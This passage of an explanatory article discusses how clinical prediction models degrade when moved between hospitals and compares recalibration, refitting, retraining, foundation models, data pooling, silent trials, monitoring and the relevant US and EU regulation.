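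A developer selling to many hospitals could reasonably ask clinicians how far practice could plausibly differ, then compare the models' worst errors within that range. Among the models that are nowhere in that range worse than the care patients would get without them, the developer can then choose the one with the lowest average error. A single hospital has a simpler choice because only the error on its own patients matters to it.

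Squared error and AUROC measure harm only indirectly. A missed case of sepsis can kill the patient, while a false alarm takes up staff time and may lead to an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The hospital where a model has the worst AUROC isn't necessarily the one where it does the most harm, particularly if staff there act on every alert.

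## Can local data or larger training sets do the job instead?

A stable model is designed to ignore differences in practice. A hospital that knows the outcomes of some of its own patients can instead adjust an imported model to local practice. Developers can also train on much more outside data, hoping the model will work at a new hospital without adjustment.

### Recalibrating, refitting and retraining

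Recalibration leaves the imported model alone and changes only how its score becomes a risk. The usual version is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Adjusting the baseline a raises or lowers every prediction, which corrects for an outcome that is more or less common locally. Adjusting the slope b narrows or widens the spread of predictions, which can correct overconfident risk estimates like those Singh and colleagues saw when they moved mortality models between hospitals.

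Refitting keeps the model's structure but re-estimates its weights using data from local patients. Full retraining re-estimates everything, starting either from the imported model or from scratch.

Analysts need more outcome events to estimate more parameters. If 10% of patients have the outcome, 1,000 local patients (100 events) are enough to estimate the baseline odds to within about a fifth. With 100 patients (10 events), the estimate is uncertain by a factor of about two. Singh and colleagues' data probably included too few deaths for models with 14 features. The table gives rough guides.

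| Method | What it can correct | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration, baseline only | A more or less common outcome | About 100 events |
| Recalibration, baseline and slope | Predictions that are also too extreme or too cautious | One to several hundred events |
| Refitting | A feature whose meaning has changed | Hundreds of events, more with many features |
| Full retraining | New features and new combinations of features | Thousands to tens of thousands of patients |

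In the supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) similarly match remedies to causes. They suggest recalibration when a disease becomes more or less common, and retraining when doctors adopt a new treatment. For changes in ordering habits, they suggest retraining or redefining the features, and list stable models as another option.

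#### When a feature's meaning has reversed

The lung cancer example shows why recalibration can't repair every model. Hospital 1 gives aspirin mostly to smokers and hospital 2 mostly to non-smokers. Suppose hospital 2 imports hospital 1's model and recalibrates it with unlimited local data. The best values are a = −0.48 and b = 0.72.

| Patient | Imported model | After recalibration | True risk at hospital 2 |
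|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and pain | 61% | 46% | 32% |
| Pain, no aspirin | 19% | 18% | 44% |
| Aspirin, no pain | 11% | 12% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 1.5% | 2.9% | 4.7% |

The average prediction now matches the overall cancer rate, and the calibration slope is 1, so the model would pass the usual checks. But the mean squared distance between its predictions and the true risks has fallen only from 0.0150 to 0.0142, and predictions for patients with pain who don't take aspirin are slightly less accurate than before.

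A positive slope keeps patients in the same order, and here the order is wrong. A negative slope would reverse the meaning of chest pain too, although pain is still a sign of cancer. Hospital 2 needs to change the weight on aspirin without changing the rest, which means refitting. (Replacing each of the four scores with its local cancer rate would also work, but only because each score belongs to one kind of patient. In a model with 50 features, many kinds of patient share a score.)

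Analysts could detect the problem with a fairly small local sample if they looked at patients who have pain and do not take aspirin. Among 200 patients at hospital 2, about 30 would be in this group. About 13 of them would have cancer, while the recalibrated model predicts five.

*Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (2018) describes rescaling each feature by the new hospital's own average and spread, which can be done without knowing any outcomes. This would correct for a laboratory that reports higher values, but it would also hide that a hospital's patients are sicker than average.

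### Sepsis models in three databases

*Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using local data. The researchers trained three types of neural network to predict sepsis six hours ahead, using 216,536 intensive care stays from HiRID in Switzerland, MIMIC-IV in Boston and eICU.

They first measured how far 48 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, differed between databases. The two American databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, had statistically significant differences in all four summary measures for 29 features, the most of any pair. But only seven features differed by a medium or large amount, compared with 16 between eICU and the Swiss data and 18 between MIMIC-IV and the Swiss data. The American databases are the largest, so even trivial differences between them are statistically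 significant. Some differences may come from how the data were recorded. For example, values for one type of white blood cell ranged from 0 to 100% in one database and from 0 to 10% in the others.

The table shows the AUROC of one type of network, used unchanged at a new site or trained only on that site's patients.

| Trained on → used on | Imported model, unchanged | Local model, 5% of local data | Local model, 10% | Local model, all |
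|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV → HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| eICU → HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.748 |
| HiRID → MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.750 |
| HiRID → eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.702 |

The imported models scored 0.06 to 0.09 lower than a model trained on local data could. In HiRID, a local model trained on 5% of the data (about 1,200 stays, 76 of them with sepsis) did much worse than either imported model. With twice as much data, it did about as well as they did.

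#### Which strategy won

Tranchellini and colleagues also tried four ways of combining outside and local data. Fine-tuning updates only the last layers of the imported network, and what they call retraining updates all of its layers. Fusion trains one network on both sets of patients. Domain adaptation does the same but penalizes differences in the network's internal features between the two sites.

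| Local stays available | Best strategy, averaged over the tests |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation |
| More than 32,000 | Fusion by AUROC, local training alone by precision-recall |

Fine-tuning, the most common approach in earlier studies, consistently did worse than retraining. This may be because the frozen layers still combine measurements in ways that suited the first hospital. The comparison wasn't quite equal, though, because the researchers added protection against overfitting only when retraining.

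One of the domain adaptation methods was CORAL. It had not reliably beaten ordinary training when Rockenschaub and colleagues used it without data from the new site. Here the network also learned from local patients with known outcomes, which would make it less likely to discard information that matters locally.

The boundaries between the three groups are less general than they look. HiRID has only about 24,000 training stays, so it never appears as the new site in the largest group. In every test in that group, the outside data came from HiRID and included fewer stays than the local data, so it isn't surprising that they added little.

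The study is also a limited test of treatment policy. Inspired oxygen was the only treatment among the 48 features, although the networks also received markers for missing values and could have learned testing habits from them. The sepsis label required at least three days of antibiotics, so it depended partly on local prescribing.

### Does more outside data solve the problem?

A foundation model is a large model that learns general patterns from many records, usually without a specified outcome to predict, before developers apply it to particular tasks. Burger, Chopard and colleagues (2025) describe one in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care*. They trained it on more than a billion measurements from 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China, to predict when events in a record would occur. They report that it outperformed conventional models and other recent foundation models,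 including at hospitals that were not in its training data.

Londschien and colleagues report that quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. The number of local patients that outside data can replace therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of outside patients. If 100,000 outside patients were as useful as 3,000 local ones, it would take 400,000 to match 6,000 local patients and 10 million to match 30,000.

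At new hospitals, the foundation model performed about as well as a model trained on several thousand local patients. Londschien and colleagues' much simpler boosted trees gave similar results. A small hospital might take years to collect data on that many patients.

#### Models that read the whole record

In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of foundation model on 122,251 intensive care patients from Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Boston. They turned each record into a sequence of events, such as a test order, a drug dose or a transfer, and trained the model to predict the next event. They then applied logistic regression to the model's summary of the first 24 hours to predict 12 later outcomes.

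| Model | AUROC, same health system | AUROC, another health system | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event model | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| Boosted trees | 0.793 | 0.715 | 0.079 |
| Logistic regression on the raw events | 0.764 | 0.687 | 0.077 |

This is encouraging because the records contained treatments and test orders. But the paper's description suggests that Burkhart and colleagues fitted the final logistic regression to each health system's own patients, even when the event model came from elsewhere. If so, part of the event model's advantage came from this refitting, because the boosted trees were not fitted to local outcomes.

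Three of the 12 outcomes were treatments: ventilation, drugs to raise blood pressure, and continuous dialysis. A model that predicts the next event also has to learn what staff usually do, so its summary of a patient may include local treatment practice. Burkhart and colleagues suggest training future models to represent the patient's health rather than care and documentation habits.

Pooling data from all three health systems raised the event model's AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816. Federated learning, in which each hospital trains on its own records and shares only the model's weights, came close to pooling but didn't consistently beat local training. Outside data helped most when local data were scarce, and local models became competitive after about 3,000 patients. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) likewise reports the clearest gains on datasets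 with fewer than 5,000 samples.

Pretraining on records from one country can help a model predict outcomes in another. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) pretrained models on Taiwan's national insurance records and adapted them to MIMIC-IV. For predicting death, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.503 without pretraining, 0.569 with Taiwanese pretraining and 0.593 with pretraining on MIMIC-IV itself. The Taiwanese records therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit of local ones for predicting death, and about two thirds for predicting long stays.

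Some of the loss in such transfers is technical. *PORTER* (2026) points out that a model with a fixed vocabulary has to drop any event that its first hospital never recorded. The paper's model takes a text description of each event as input, so it can handle a new drug or test. But a description of donepezil doesn't include whether the local clinic prescribes it early or late.

At least one recent model needed almost no local work. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) used a model from one hospital to identify self-harm in nurses' notes at two others. At the harder of the two, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.816, compared with 0.824 when the researchers trained the final stage locally. Staff write triage notes before most treatment begins, which may be one reason the model worked so well at other hospitals.

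#### More hospitals or more patients?

Training on more patients from hospital 1 would not correct its lung cancer model, which would still give a patient who takes aspirin and has pain a risk of 61%. If developers added an equal number of patients from hospital 2, half of the smokers and half of the non-smokers in the combined data would take aspirin, so aspirin use would no longer be associated with smoking. A model trained on the combined data would predict a risk of 50% for the same patient, as graph surgery did, and developers would not need a causal graph.

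Pooling works here because the two policies cancel out. If nine of ten hospitals prescribed like hospital 1, the pooled model would stay close to hospital 1's. Like graph surgery, pooling makes predictions at hospital 1 less accurate.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) describes this trade-off in general terms. A larger dataset reduces random error, but a new source may make the training data less like the data from the hospital where the model will run. In the paper's eICU experiments, adding another hospital's data sometimes made predictions worse. The paper suggests measuring how much each candidate hospital differs from the target hospital and adding the most similar ones first.

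That advice suits a developer who knows where the model will be used. When the destination is unknown, training on several databases reduces the risk of choosing a poor one. Rockenschaub and colleagues found that this gave roughly the same performance as training on the best single database, which a developer usually can't identify in advance.

No study of real data has clearly separated the benefit of adding hospitals from the benefit of adding patients. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) lists this as an open question for features that reflect how often staff measure things. It warns that a model may work for new patients but not under new measurement habits. Even a model trained on a thousand hospitals learns only the range of practice, so it would still need local data to place a new hospital within that range.

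### Checking a model before and during use

Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently, so that staff can compare its predictions with outcomes before any clinician sees them. This tests the model on the hospital's own patients, coding and ordering habits without affecting anyone's care.

A silent trial still needs enough outcomes. With 100 events among 1,000 patients, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.05, more than twice the median loss in Singh and colleagues' tests between hospitals. A unit with ten events a month would need ten months to collect that many. Checking patient groups that local clinicians treat differently from clinicians at other hospitals takes longer, though a large error, like the one for patients with pain and no aspirin, would show up sooner.

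#### Why one external validation is not enough

An external validation site may not resemble the hospital that wants to use the model. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) held out each of five hospitals in turn. Models appeared to do worse at four of them, but at three of those four the gap shrank or disappeared among patients who resembled those in the development data. A hospital with similar patients might reject a suitable model because of a poor result elsewhere, and a good result elsewhere can also mislead.

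Validations also go out of date. Ji, Alaa and Sontag, in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, examined 1,010 prediction tasks between 2015 and 2020, and counted a task as shifted if an older model was no longer the best for it. Only 9.7% had shifted for the whole population, but 93% had shifted for some group of patients. The study used an algorithm to search for affected groups, some of which may be small, so the 93% doesn't mean that nearly every model fails. But it does suggest that a hospital should repeat its validation, and check performance within groups of patients as well as overall.

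#### Monitoring before the outcomes arrive

A hospital has to wait a month to check a prediction of 30-day readmission, and ten years to check some predictions of cardiovascular risk. Analysts therefore look for earlier signs of trouble in the features or the predictions.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring of a model that predicted death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compared the recent distribution of the model's predictions with an earlier one. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After these changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. This is some of the more direct evidence that a change in practice can harm a model, although other things may have changed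 over the same period.

A monitor of this kind can also raise a false alarm when more young patients arrive, because the predictions change even if each one is right. It can miss a real problem when treatment drop-in increases, for example through wider use of statins, because the predicted risks become too high even though the features and predictions stay the same. Finlayson and colleagues cite a cardiovascular model that became miscalibrated over time, probably because of statins. Detecting this kind of error requires data on outcomes, which the model itself can distort once it guides care.

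Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to update the model, which worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The best version trained on the previous 60 days of data. Longer training made the model overfit and lose what it had learned earlier. The paper reports that the updated model's AUROC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored 0.56 or below, which is hard to reconcile with the much smaller losses elsewhere in the study. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size.

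The data addition dilemma recurred when the researchers fine-tuned the model on data from other hospitals. The more community-hospital data they used, the worse the model did at academic hospitals.

#### What the law requires

American and European law puts most of these duties on manufacturers. US law allows the Food and Drug Administration to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned updates, such as retraining on new data, without applying again each time. Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a device, provided that the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

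In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also requires training and test data to take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting where the system will run. Hospitals that use such a system must monitor it according to the manufacturer's instructions. The AI Act's duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in late 2026. Neither law sets a minimum number of local patients or events for checking a system.
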